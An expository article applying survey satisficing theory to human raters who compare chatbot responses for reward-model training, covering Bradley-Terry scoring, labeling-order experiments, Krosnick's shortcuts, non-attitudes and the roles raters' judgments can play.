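# Survey satisficing theory as a model of how raters compare AI responses

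## The rating task and the survey question

Survey satisficing theory explains what people do when answering a question well takes more work than they want to do. They satisfice, meaning they settle for an answer that is good enough instead of working out the best one. The theory was developed for questionnaires and interviews. It may also apply to a newer kind of work, in which companies pay raters to compare responses written by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a preference comparison, a rater sees one prompt and two responses and picks one of the responses.

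Developers rely on such comparisons because nobody has managed to write a formula for a good response. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book on the training method of that name (RLHF), Lambert adds that people find it much easier to tell a good response from a bad one than to write a good one themselves.

### One comparison, from prompt to reward model

Suppose a user has asked a chatbot how to recover a deposit from a former landlord. The rater sees the request with two responses below it. Response A has headings, a numbered list of steps and a draft letter. Response B is half as long, uses plain paragraphs, and warns that the deadline depends on where the tenant lives. The rater has already studied the project's instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The rater reads both responses, decides which serves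 the user better, clicks on it and moves on to the next task.

Many projects ask raters to mark their preference on a scale rather than just pick a response. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without a tie from early work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's researchers still reduced each answer on the eight-point scale to a binary signal before training, so slight and strong preferences for the same response became identical data. The choice is also purely relative, so one response is recorded as the winner even if both are wrong.

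*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report from the news site 404 Media, describes a fuller version of the task at OpenAI. Hundreds of contractors read real prompts from ChatGPT users, summarize what they think each user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. A prompt may come with a whole conversation, and sometimes a summary of the user's earlier activity with the chatbot. According to one instruction guide, responses should show an understanding of the user's intent, provide accurate help, and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in style.

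The choices then go into a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

P is the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B, and r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the difference in scores, r_A − r_B, into a number between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. The reward model predicts that raters will pick A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5.

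Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives higher probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one. After many thousands of comparisons, developers use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

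The formula does not include how the rater reached the choice. For the same pair of responses, a click after five minutes of reading and a click after ten seconds change the scores by the same amount. Statisticians can account for more than the choice itself. Raters differ in reliability and human feedback is expensive, so a technical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), covers how a developer should choose which comparisons to send to which raters to learn the most about the reward model on a limited budget.

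### Who compares responses in 2026

Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. Developers mostly buy the work from specialized vendors. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Some of them work through Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals are on its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes them as professionals who have lost their jobs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

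Raters do more than compare responses. The feature on 凤凰网 follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, through two Mercor projects. In the first, she and several hundred others wrote sample questions, ideal responses, and long lists of criteria for an ideal response, spending several hours on each task. In the second, she assessed conversations between a chatbot and real users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The article presents the criteria lists as a reaction to the limits of plain scoring, which had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were not reliable enough for much real work.

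Human raters no longer make some of the comparisons. Developers can build preference data without a rater by using a program to check, for example, whether a mathematical result is right or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. Many teams also use a language model to compare responses. Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models.

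People still judge responses where no such check exists. Project Lily's contractors help make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as a person, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Researchers also collect new comparisons to study new questions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how models should use what they remember about a user, participants extracted a profile of themselves from their own accounts and later said which responses they preferred.

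How much text a rater has to read is harder to establish, and Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. Length depends on the prompt. A factual question may get a one-paragraph response, while a request for a report may get several pages. A rater needs about five minutes to read two 600-word responses at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for adults reading English. Reading the prompt and any earlier conversation takes more time, as does checking facts.

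### The four steps of answering

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps: interpret the question, retrieve the relevant information, combine it into a judgment, and report the result in the form the questionnaire allows. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, take this scheme from the psychologist Roger Tourangeau and his co-authors and point out that errors can occur at every step. People may misread a word, forget an event, put too little effort into combining what they recall, or find no option that matches their answer. They may also return to an earlier step, for example when the answer options change how they understand the question.

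The scheme carries over to a preference comparison with one large change, in the second row below.

| Step | "How many hours of television did you watch per day last week?" | "Which response is better?" |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Does a film on a phone count? | What did the user want, and what do the instructions mean by "better"? |
| Retrieve | Recall the evenings of the past week | Read the prompt and both responses |
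| Judge | Estimate an average | Weigh accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone |
| Report | Pick a number or a range | Pick A or B, or a point on a scale |

A survey respondent mostly searches memory, while a rater mostly reads text on a screen. Nobody else can see or repeat the respondent's search, but a second person can read the same two responses and find an error the rater missed. A short survey question can require a long search of memory, and the respondent decides when to stop. A rater's effort grows with the number of words, and the obvious way to reduce it is to leave some of them unread.

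Both tasks involve reading and memory, so the contrast is one of degree. Survey respondents have to read the question and its options, and Eckman and her co-authors cite eye-tracking studies in which people skipped some of the options in a tick-all-that-apply list. Raters need memory to notice that a response gives the wrong legal deadline, and to keep response A in mind while they read response B.

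Eckman and colleagues list further differences between surveys and labeling, the general term for attaching human judgments to data so that a model can learn from them. A survey asks many different questions and then ends, whereas a labeling task repeats nearly the same question until the worker stops. Surveys also usually ask people about themselves, while labeling tasks usually ask about something else. Preference comparisons fall in between, because raters judge a text but are often asked for their opinion of it.

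### How survey methodologists came to study labeling

The first experiments dealt with tweets. Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, had 1,007 people from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, label 20 tweets each as hate speech, offensive language or neither. One group saw a single question with the three categories. A second group first answered whether a tweet contained hate speech and, only after a no, whether it contained offensive language. A third group started with offensive language and went on to hate speech only after a yes. (Half of the participants also had a "don't know" option, which very few used.)

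In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), participants given the single question marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. When hate speech came first, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4%, a total of 82%. When offensive language came first, they were 39.3% for hate speech and 33.8% for offensive language, a total of 73%.

Part of that gap may come from raters saving effort. They could finish a tweet by answering yes to the first question in the version that opened with hate speech, and by answering no in the version that opened with offensive language. Survey respondents sometimes learn which answer triggers follow-up questions and avoid giving it, a habit called motivated misreporting. The percentages moved in the direction this habit would produce, but the design cannot separate it from an effect of order alone.

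The order of the tweets also mattered. Participants labeled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful ones, and 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. It can occur without laziness, because a careful person's sense of what counts as hateful can also shift.

In the larger 2023 experiment, Kern and colleagues removed the shortcut through the follow-up question by having every participant judge both categories for each tweet they labeled. They randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts and collected three labels per layout for each of 3,000 tweets.

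| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

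The single screen, which takes the fewest clicks, produced the fewest hate speech and offensive language labels. In the last two layouts, each category received fewer labels when it came in the second pass, and the researchers suggest fatigue may be why. They also trained a language classifier, BERT, on each set of labels. For offensive language, the single-screen labels produced the weakest classifier, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%, against 79.2% to 80.2% for the other layouts. The single screen was not the worst for hate speech. The true labels were unknown, so the higher rates on separate screens could reflect either closer attention or the well-known tendency to say yes to yes/no questions.

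Eckman, Plank and Kreuter brought the general argument together in 2024. They wrote that labeling looks to a worker much like a web survey, with a prompt and a set of closed answers. Their example was the form on which raters judged responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. If the tasks are alike, labels should show the known weaknesses of survey answers, including satisficing, order effects and too much trust in a suggested answer. They expected opinion tasks, including RLHF, to suffer most. They also worried that the traits that draw people to labeling may affect how they label. They explicitly presented much of this as hypothesis. The experimental support came largely from tweets, which take seconds to read, so it bears far more on judging and reporting than on whether people skip parts of a long text.

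In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. When participants had to type the right value to flag an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. This is closer to a rater's situation than the tweets were, because the evidence was on the screen and a little extra work changed how people used it.

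Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turned the survey view into a statistical model. They treat a label as the true value plus error from three sources: the item's difficulty, the person's lasting tendencies, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. A second version allows the true value to differ between people. They expect long and technical texts to increase the error from difficulty, because such texts demand more effort.

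By May 2026, survey professionals were being taught the subject at the conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) taught it in a course, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, and used the question of which response is "better" as an example of a subjective task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply the survey critique directly to preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that developers need to find out whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

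## Satisficing, from Simon's theory of choice to Krosnick's theory of surveys

The idea of satisficing began as a criticism of economics. Economists in the early 1950s described a chooser who knows every option, can rank every outcome, and can calculate which option leads to the best one. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that there was no evidence that people do, or even can, perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a theory of choice for people with limited information and limited ability to compute. He introduced the name in a 1956 sequel about the environments in which people choose. In their systematic review *Satisficing in Surveys*, Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019) credit the concept to the 1956 paper.

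### The first acceptable offer

Simon's main simplification was to have the chooser sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of grading them. The line between the two is the aspiration level. In Simon's example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, and the seller doesn't distinguish between them.

Any seller would rather have $25,000, but Simon pointed out that the seller may never have both offers in hand. Buyers may come one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer that reaches the aspiration level and stops searching.

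Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions from the middle of a game, where the next sixteen moves can unfold in roughly 10²⁴ legal ways. Because he looked for a good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each position.

The aspiration level rises when a chooser finds acceptable options easily and falls when they are hard to find, so a seller who keeps refusing offers eventually becomes willing to accept one. A chooser who finds nothing acceptable can also look for more options, and Simon thought that more persistent choosers would search more and lower their standards less.

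Many choices involve several qualities that have no common measure. Simon mentions a person who compares two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. Such a person can set a separate aspiration level for each quality and accept an option if

V_i ≥ k_i for every quality i

where V_i is the option's value on quality i and k_i is the lowest acceptable value. A job with a high salary in a terrible climate fails, however high the salary. The person never has to decide how much money a better climate is worth. A rater could treat accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone in the same way, and so avoid the hardest part of the judgment, which is weighing them against each other.

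### A house sale in numbers

Suppose a seller receives one offer a week and starts with an aspiration level of $290,000. After each week without an acceptable offer, the seller lowers that level by $5,000. The $5,000 step is invented, because Simon gave only the general principle. A second seller receives the same offers but keeps a fixed threshold of $280,000.

| Week | Offer | First seller's aspiration level | Second seller's threshold |
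|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $251,000 | $290,000 | $280,000 |
| 2 | $262,000 | $285,000 | $280,000 |
| 3 | $243,000 | $280,000 | $280,000 |
| 4 | $276,000 | $275,000: sells | $280,000 |
| 5 | $284,000 | | $280,000: sells |

The second seller knows two things that the first does not. Any offer between $200,000 and $300,000 is equally likely, and every extra week on the market costs $2,000. With this information, the seller can calculate the best threshold. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. The best threshold is the price at which the expected gain from one more offer equals the cost of waiting for it:

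E[max(X − R, 0)] = c

X is the next offer, R is the threshold and c is the weekly cost. E is the expected value, the average over all possible offers. If R is $280,000, the next offer has a 20% chance of beating it, and offers that beat it do so by $10,000 on average. The expected gain is 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000, which equals the weekly cost.

Here the second seller ends up $6,000 ahead after paying for the extra week. Other offers could have favored the first seller, because the calculated threshold is best only on average. If waiting cost $8,000 a week, the best threshold would drop to $260,000, and the second seller would have sold in week 2.

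Both sellers accept the first offer that reaches a threshold, so an outsider who saw only the sales could not tell them apart. A threshold that falls over time would not distinguish them either, because the optimal threshold can also fall. Simon worked out the optimal prices for a seller who knows the distribution of offers and has to sell by a certain date. Each day, the seller should refuse any offer below the average price they can expect from waiting. With the offers above, no weekly cost and three weeks left, the seller takes any offer in the last week, for an average of $250,000. The threshold in the second week is therefore $250,000. An offer that week is equally likely to be acceptable, and worth $275,000 on average, or to be refused for a wait worth $250,000. The threshold in the first week is the average of the two, $262,500.

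The two differ in where the threshold comes from. The optimal seller derives it from the costs and the whole distribution of future offers. Simon's seller lacks this information, so starts with a high threshold and adjusts it as offers come in. Simon thought people were capable of this looser kind of rationality in a wide range of practical situations.

The same doubt arises when a rater picks one response without reading the other. The rater may have found the first response good enough, or may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the other was unlikely to be better by enough to justify another two and a half minutes of reading.

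### What "good enough" means with two responses

A preference comparison does not fit Simon's account well, because both responses are on the screen from the start and the rater can go back and forth between them. Simon did allow for several offers on the same day, in which case the seller takes the highest acceptable one. But the seller can see at a glance which price is higher, while the rater's whole task is to work out which of two 600-word responses is better.

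The question also differs. Developers ask which response is better, but a rater may find both acceptable, or neither. A rater who finds neither acceptable usually cannot look for a third response, and has to choose one anyway if the form has no tie option or skip button.

"Take the first acceptable option" can therefore mean two things. In the first sense, the aspiration level applies to a response. The rater reads response A and, if it is good enough, picks it without reading B. In the earlier example about a landlord and a deposit, a rater who is satisfied with A's draft letter never learns that B contains a warning about deadlines. If A is not good enough and the rater must choose one, the rater can pick B unread, so this rule never requires reading both responses.

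On the second interpretation, the aspiration level applies to the choice. The rater takes a shortcut by reading only part of each response, perhaps the opening paragraphs, and stopping as soon as one seems good enough to choose over the other. This rater may also miss the warning about deadlines if it comes near the end of B.

Preference data can be used to test the first reading, which implies that an option's position alone affects how often people choose it (an order effect). Suppose a rater finds 70% of responses acceptable, always starts with A, and follows this rule strictly. The rater will then choose A 70% of the time, whatever B contains. If the aspiration level rises until only 40% of responses are acceptable, the rater will choose A 40% of the time and B 60%. The first response therefore has an advantage only when most responses are acceptable.

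A developer can look for this by showing raters the same pair in both orders. For example, a pair might contain two acceptable responses, one clearly better than the other. Four in five raters read both and pick the better one, while the rest take the first acceptable response they read. The better response then wins every time when it comes first and 80% of the time when it comes second. The 20-point gap equals the share of raters who stopped early.

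Real data would be harder to interpret. Raters who read both responses but read the second less carefully would also produce a gap, and the gap would shrink if some raters started with B. Records of what was on each rater's screen, or where they looked, would help distinguish these explanations, because under the first explanation raters leave one response largely unread.

The second reading is much harder to test. It implies no particular order effect, since the rater samples both responses, but it does imply that raters will miss differences late in the text. A researcher could check this by planting errors at the beginning of some responses and at the end of others. However, people who skim for any other reason would miss the late errors too. Nobody can observe the point at which a response seemed good enough to choose, so evidence could fit this reading without confirming it.

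### Weak and strong satisficing

Survey researchers applied Simon's idea in the 1980s. In *Satisficing*, a technical report for a large American survey, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) pointed out that interviewers ask people for a great deal of mental effort and offer little in return. Respondents have to count their visits to the doctor over a year, or give considered views on one political controversy after another. Some enjoy it or want to help, but many probably lose patience early in the interview. Krosnick and Alwin suggested that these people start giving merely satisfactory answers.

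In 1991 Krosnick built this into a general theory with two forms of satisficing. In weak satisficing, people retrieve information, or combine it into a judgment, in an incomplete or biased way. In strong satisficing, they do neither. Krosnick's 1999 review of the field, *Survey Research*, describes both forms in terms of the four steps of answering. People who optimize carry out every step with care. Weak satisficers go through all four less thoroughly. Strong satisficers interpret the question superficially, skip retrieval and judgment, and give an answer that will look reasonable to the interviewer. They may take a cue from the question's wording, or pick an answer arbitrarily if the wording offers none.

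Krosnick places survey responses on a continuum of thoroughness, from optimizing to strong satisficing. The same person can move along it during one interview, and how far they move depends on the difficulty of the task and on their ability and motivation.

Satisficing meant something different in Krosnick's theory than in Simon's. Simon doubted that people could find the best option in complex choices. In survey theory, respondents can optimize, since this only means doing each step fully and carefully, and those who satisfice do less than they could have. Simon's seller bears the consequences of the price they accept, whereas a survey respondent loses little by giving a poor answer. A satisficing respondent only has to give an answer that will pass as reasonable. Raters are in a similar position, because other people will use the chatbot they help to train, although someone may check their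 work.

For a rater, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Optimizing | Weak satisficing | Strong satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Work out what the user wanted and which instructions apply | Skim the prompt and rely on a rough idea of "better" from earlier tasks | Glance at the prompt |
| Retrieve | Read both responses in full and check doubtful facts | Read one response and skim the other, or skim both | Skip this step |
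| Judge | Weigh accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone | Settle on the first difference that seems to matter | Skip this step |
| Report | Choose the point on the scale that fits the judgment | Choose a point on the right side without much thought about strength | Click on the longer or tidier response, or on either one |

The two interpretations of "good enough" mostly belong in the middle column. A rater who reads response A closely and chooses it has retrieved some information and judged it, even if they didn't read response B.

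The last column fits raters less neatly than it fits survey respondents. A respondent who skips retrieval does not search their memory and takes any cue from the wording of the question, while a rater takes cues from the responses themselves. A rater who notices that A is longer and has headings has already learned a little about A, which may even be useful if the longer responses in a project tend to be better. The simplest rule is to call the choice strong satisficing when the rater has not read the content, but the boundary is less clear than in a survey.

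### Krosnick's list of shortcuts

Krosnick's 1991 paper lists six ways people can satisfice when they answer survey questions. They may choose the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever a question asserts, or endorse the status quo over change. They may also give different items the same rating, say "don't know" instead of reporting an opinion, or choose at random. Choosing the first reasonable option is Simon's rule applied to a list of possible answers.

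Krosnick's review presents much evidence that people lean toward agreeing with statements. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In more than 40 studies, answers to such opposed pairs had an average correlation of only −0.22, whereas consistent answers would have produced a correlation much closer to −1. People even lean toward "agree" when there is no question and they only have to guess which answer an experimenter has in mind.

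A rater who sees two unlabeled responses has no assertion to agree with. Raters could still take the shortcut of agreeing if the form suggested an answer, for instance by showing another model's verdict, just as the form in the emissions-report experiment showed an AI's figures. Endorsing the status quo has no obvious counterpart either, unless raters know which response comes from the chatbot's current version.

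Krosnick and Alwin reported on undifferentiated ratings in 1987. In the 1980 General Social Survey, interviewers had roughly a third of the 1,468 participants rate 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, good manners and self-control, from "extremely important" to "not important at all." Almost 10% gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two.

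Earlier studies had asked parents to rank the qualities and found that those who valued independence tended to put less weight on conformity. In Krosnick and Alwin's full sample of ratings, the correlation between the two values was only −0.12, but it strengthened to as much as −0.47 as they removed people who barely distinguished between the qualities. This is weaker evidence of satisficing than it looks, because somebody may sincerely believe that all 13 qualities are extremely important, and removing people who rate everything alike tends to push such correlations downward whatever their reasons. Krosnick and Alwin acknowledged that they had no direct way to tell who was satisficing.

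A plain choice between A and B rules out the shortcut of giving every item the same score, much as a ranking does. The shortcut returns when a project also asks for separate scores. A rater who has to score two responses on accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone can enter 4 out of 5 for all eight scores and move on.

"Don't know" answers are harder to interpret. Krosnick and Alwin cite an example from the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who asked Americans whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations really wanted peace with Israel. When the questions did not mention a no-opinion option, people who believed the Russian leaders had good intentions usually believed the Arab nations did too. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, and the analysis left out those who said no, the relationship disappeared.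 Krosnick and Alwin could not say which result was right. Some people may have said they had no opinion to save effort, and others may have made one up when the question did not offer that option.

The first possibility later became the standard view. An influential 2002 analysis, based on interviews from around 1990, found that offering "don't know" discouraged people from working out an opinion and did not improve the remaining answers. *Estimating Public Opinion from Surveys*, a more recent study of questions about policy, accepts that people may satisfice in this way on certain issues but argues that the standard view should be reexamined. In a preference comparison, the nearest equivalents to "don't know" are the tie and the skip button. A tie can mean that the rater read both responses and found them equally good, or that the rater did not want to decide.

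Random choice is the extreme form of satisficing, and it is the hardest shortcut to detect in a preference comparison, because a single arbitrary click looks the same as a considered one.

### Why order matters when people satisfice

In survey experiments, people sometimes chose an option more often when it came at the start of a list (a primacy effect) and sometimes when it came at the end (a recency effect), but often the order made no difference. Krosnick found that these results made more sense once he separated the studies in which people read the options from those in which they heard them.

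Suppose a survey asks which problem facing the country is most important, and a respondent reads a printed list of possible answers from the top. People tend to think of reasons in favor of an option they are considering, which psychologists call confirmatory bias. Because most options on a questionnaire are sensible, a reason or two comes to mind easily. After an option or two, the respondent begins to tire, and thoughts about the early options interfere with thinking about later ones. An optimizing respondent still considers the remaining options carefully. A weak satisficer favors options near the top of the list, either because they consider the later ones only superficially and so think of fewer reasons to choose them, or because they stop at the first option that seems reasonable.

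When an interviewer reads the list aloud, each new option interrupts the respondent's thinking about the one before. The interviewer waits only after the last option, which is then freshest in short-term memory and gets the most thought, so confirmatory bias works in its favor. A respondent could go back to the first option and work forward, which would help the early options. But that takes more effort than starting with the option just heard, so weak satisficers will not do it often.

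The studies in Krosnick's review fit this account well. For questions whose options do not form a scale, every order effect that researchers had found with printed options was a primacy effect, and nearly all of those with spoken options were recency effects. The mechanism has exceptions. A closer look at a highly implausible option may only give people more reasons to reject it, and a moderately plausible option can seem better after a bad one and worse after a very good one.

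Most of the reasoning about fatigue and memory concerns lists, but order can also affect a choice between two options, as in a preference comparison, though the effect is usually small. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analyzed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. On average, people chose an option 2.19 percentage points more often when they heard it last than when they heard it first, which for two evenly matched options is a shift from about 48.9% to 51.1%. There was a statistically significant recency effect in 19.2% of the experiments and a significant primacy effect in 1.8%.

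Recency effects were also about 1.5 points weaker for questions that sound complete before the options arrive, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?", than for questions whose wording makes clear that options will follow, such as those that begin "Which of the following." Holbrook and colleagues suggest that some people form an answer after the first sentence and then listen only until they hear an option that matches it. This would favor the first option and offset the usual recency effect. They point out that there may therefore be as much satisficing when the order effect is weak as when it is strong.

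Satisficing works slightly differently on rating scales. Krosnick suggests that many people's opinions cover a range of a scale rather than an exact point, so a satisficer can take the first point that falls within the range. This should favor the beginning of the scale whether people read it or hear it, and most of the order effects researchers have found with rating scales are in that direction. On an eight-point preference scale, a rater who leans toward A might accept either "better" or "slightly better" and click whichever comes first. The difference between the two disappears if the developer later reduces the scale to a choice between A and B, as Anthropic's researchers did.

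Raters read the responses, so the account for printed lists seems to apply to them, and the response they read first should have the advantage. But a person can reread a list of questionnaire options in seconds because each is only a few words long, whereas a rater who finishes a 600-word response B has to remember A or go back to it. A long text resembles a spoken list in this way, and B could benefit from being fresher in memory even though A is still on the screen. Raters who stop early would then favor A, while those who read both responses once without going back might favor B. A project with both kinds of raters could show hardly any order effect overall.

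## How satisficing differs from carelessness, missing opinions and real disagreement

Satisficing describes how a person reaches an answer, but preference data usually include only the answer. In the earlier example about a landlord and a deposit, suppose response A, which includes the draft letter, gives the wrong deadline for this tenant, response B gives the right one, and a rater picks A. That choice could have at least five different causes, though a developer might attribute it to satisficing.

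| Cause | What happened | If the rater saw the pair again | If the rater read both closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | The rater skimmed, and A looked good enough to choose | Often A again, if the same feature catches the eye | The choice may change to B |
| Careless or fraudulent work | The rater clicked without looking, or had a chatbot choose | A or B, by chance or habit | The choice may change to B |
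| Non-attitude | The rater had no opinion on the matter and picked something | A or B, by chance | Still A or B, by chance |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out, such as the letter | Depends on what stands out that day | Could go either way |
| Real difference | The rater noticed the error but values the letter more, or understands "better" differently | A | A |

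The last two columns follow from the definitions. A rater who always picks the longer response will make the same choice each time a pair is shown, so repeating pairs can expose raters who guess but will miss those who consistently use a shortcut.

Carelessness is the concept closest to satisficing. In *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, Ward and Meade (2023) define careless responding as failing to read the questions or to give them enough attention, and most strong satisficing also fits that definition. The difference is in the person's aim. A satisficer wants an answer that will pass as reasonable, so they can be expected to slow down when a quick click might look wrong, while a careless rater may not mind how the answer looks. Fraud adds deception, such as when a rater secretly lets a chatbot choose on a project that forbids it.

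### People with no opinion

Some people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

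Converse considered a stark model in which some people have fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random. If s is the share with fixed opinions, then

s + (1 − s)/2 = 13/20

because people with opinions always repeat their answer and half of the guessers repeat theirs by luck. The solution is s = 0.3, so on this model only 30% of people have an opinion on the typical question.

Converse had good reason to take the model seriously, because people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers would have predicted better. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The model fitted other questions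 a little less well, which he attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds. In a later essay, he called the unstable answers non-attitudes.

Converse answered the suggestion that the questions were bad by pointing out that people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the same questions. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974), which draws on the same interviews, rejects his conclusion on the ground that a real attitude can produce somewhat different answers on different occasions. If an opinion covers a range of a scale, as Krosnick suggests, the answers of the person who holds it will also look a little unstable.

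A satisficer could have given a better answer by trying harder, whereas a person with a non-attitude can search their memory and find no opinion. This distinction is less clear for raters, because the responses can supply missing knowledge. A rater who knows nothing about deposits can learn from response B that deadlines vary. But the rater may still lack an opinion on the standard for judging the responses, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political argument.

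### Preferences formed during the task

Raters judge new texts all day, so they must form most of their preferences on the spot. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments on preferences of this kind. He thought the evidence favored the view that, when choices are complex and unfamiliar, people's preferences don't exist until they have to choose.

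Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gathered some of that evidence in a Las Vegas casino, where they offered people two bets. The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. People chose the two bets about equally often, but when asked to name a selling price for each, about 88% asked more for the riskier one. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic explains that people who set a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds.

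Low effort is not a good explanation for these reversals, because they persisted when skeptical economists offered stronger incentives. They eventually disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but ordinary rating work is very different from those markets. A project that asks raters to score responses one at a time could therefore end up with different winners from one that asks them to choose between them, even if everyone works hard.

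### What the best answer would be

Whether a rater has satisficed also depends on what a fully careful answer would have been. In an opinion survey, that answer is the respondent's own view. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely specify what it should be for raters, and distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgment can play.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreeing with them. In the evidence role, raters tell the designers something they do not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is right, or a community's opinion, such as whether a joke is offensive. Coyne places an early Anthropic project here because its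 researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" and did not filter them by agreement. In the authority role, raters decide as representatives of the public, and designers have reason to follow the verdict even if they disagree.

Suppose a rater reads the first lines of both responses about the deposit, prefers A's tone, and clicks A after ten seconds.

| What the rater should supply | What a careful answer requires | Is the ten-second choice satisficing? |
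|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgment | Applying the instructions, which put accuracy first | Yes |
| Evidence about which advice is legally correct | Reading both responses and checking the law | Yes |
| Evidence about which response users will like | Reacting as a typical user would | Perhaps not, if users also skim |
| The rater's own verdict as a member of the public | Considering whatever the rater thinks should count | Only if the rater would have cared about the deadline |

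The last row gives a single rater more authority than Coyne would. Coyne holds that a lone rater has no authority over a chatbot's behavior, but that a random or representative group might.

Instructions often don't specify the rater's role. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. A rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, community standards, or their own sense of the words. Coyne calls the resulting mixture of answers fragmentation and suggests it may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

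Careful raters can also disagree about what a word means. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each could make the same choices again a month later, so a consistency test would not flag them. To detect the disagreement, a developer would have to interview the raters or compare how different groups judge the same items.

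### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Both analyses used scores for single items rather than choices between two long responses.

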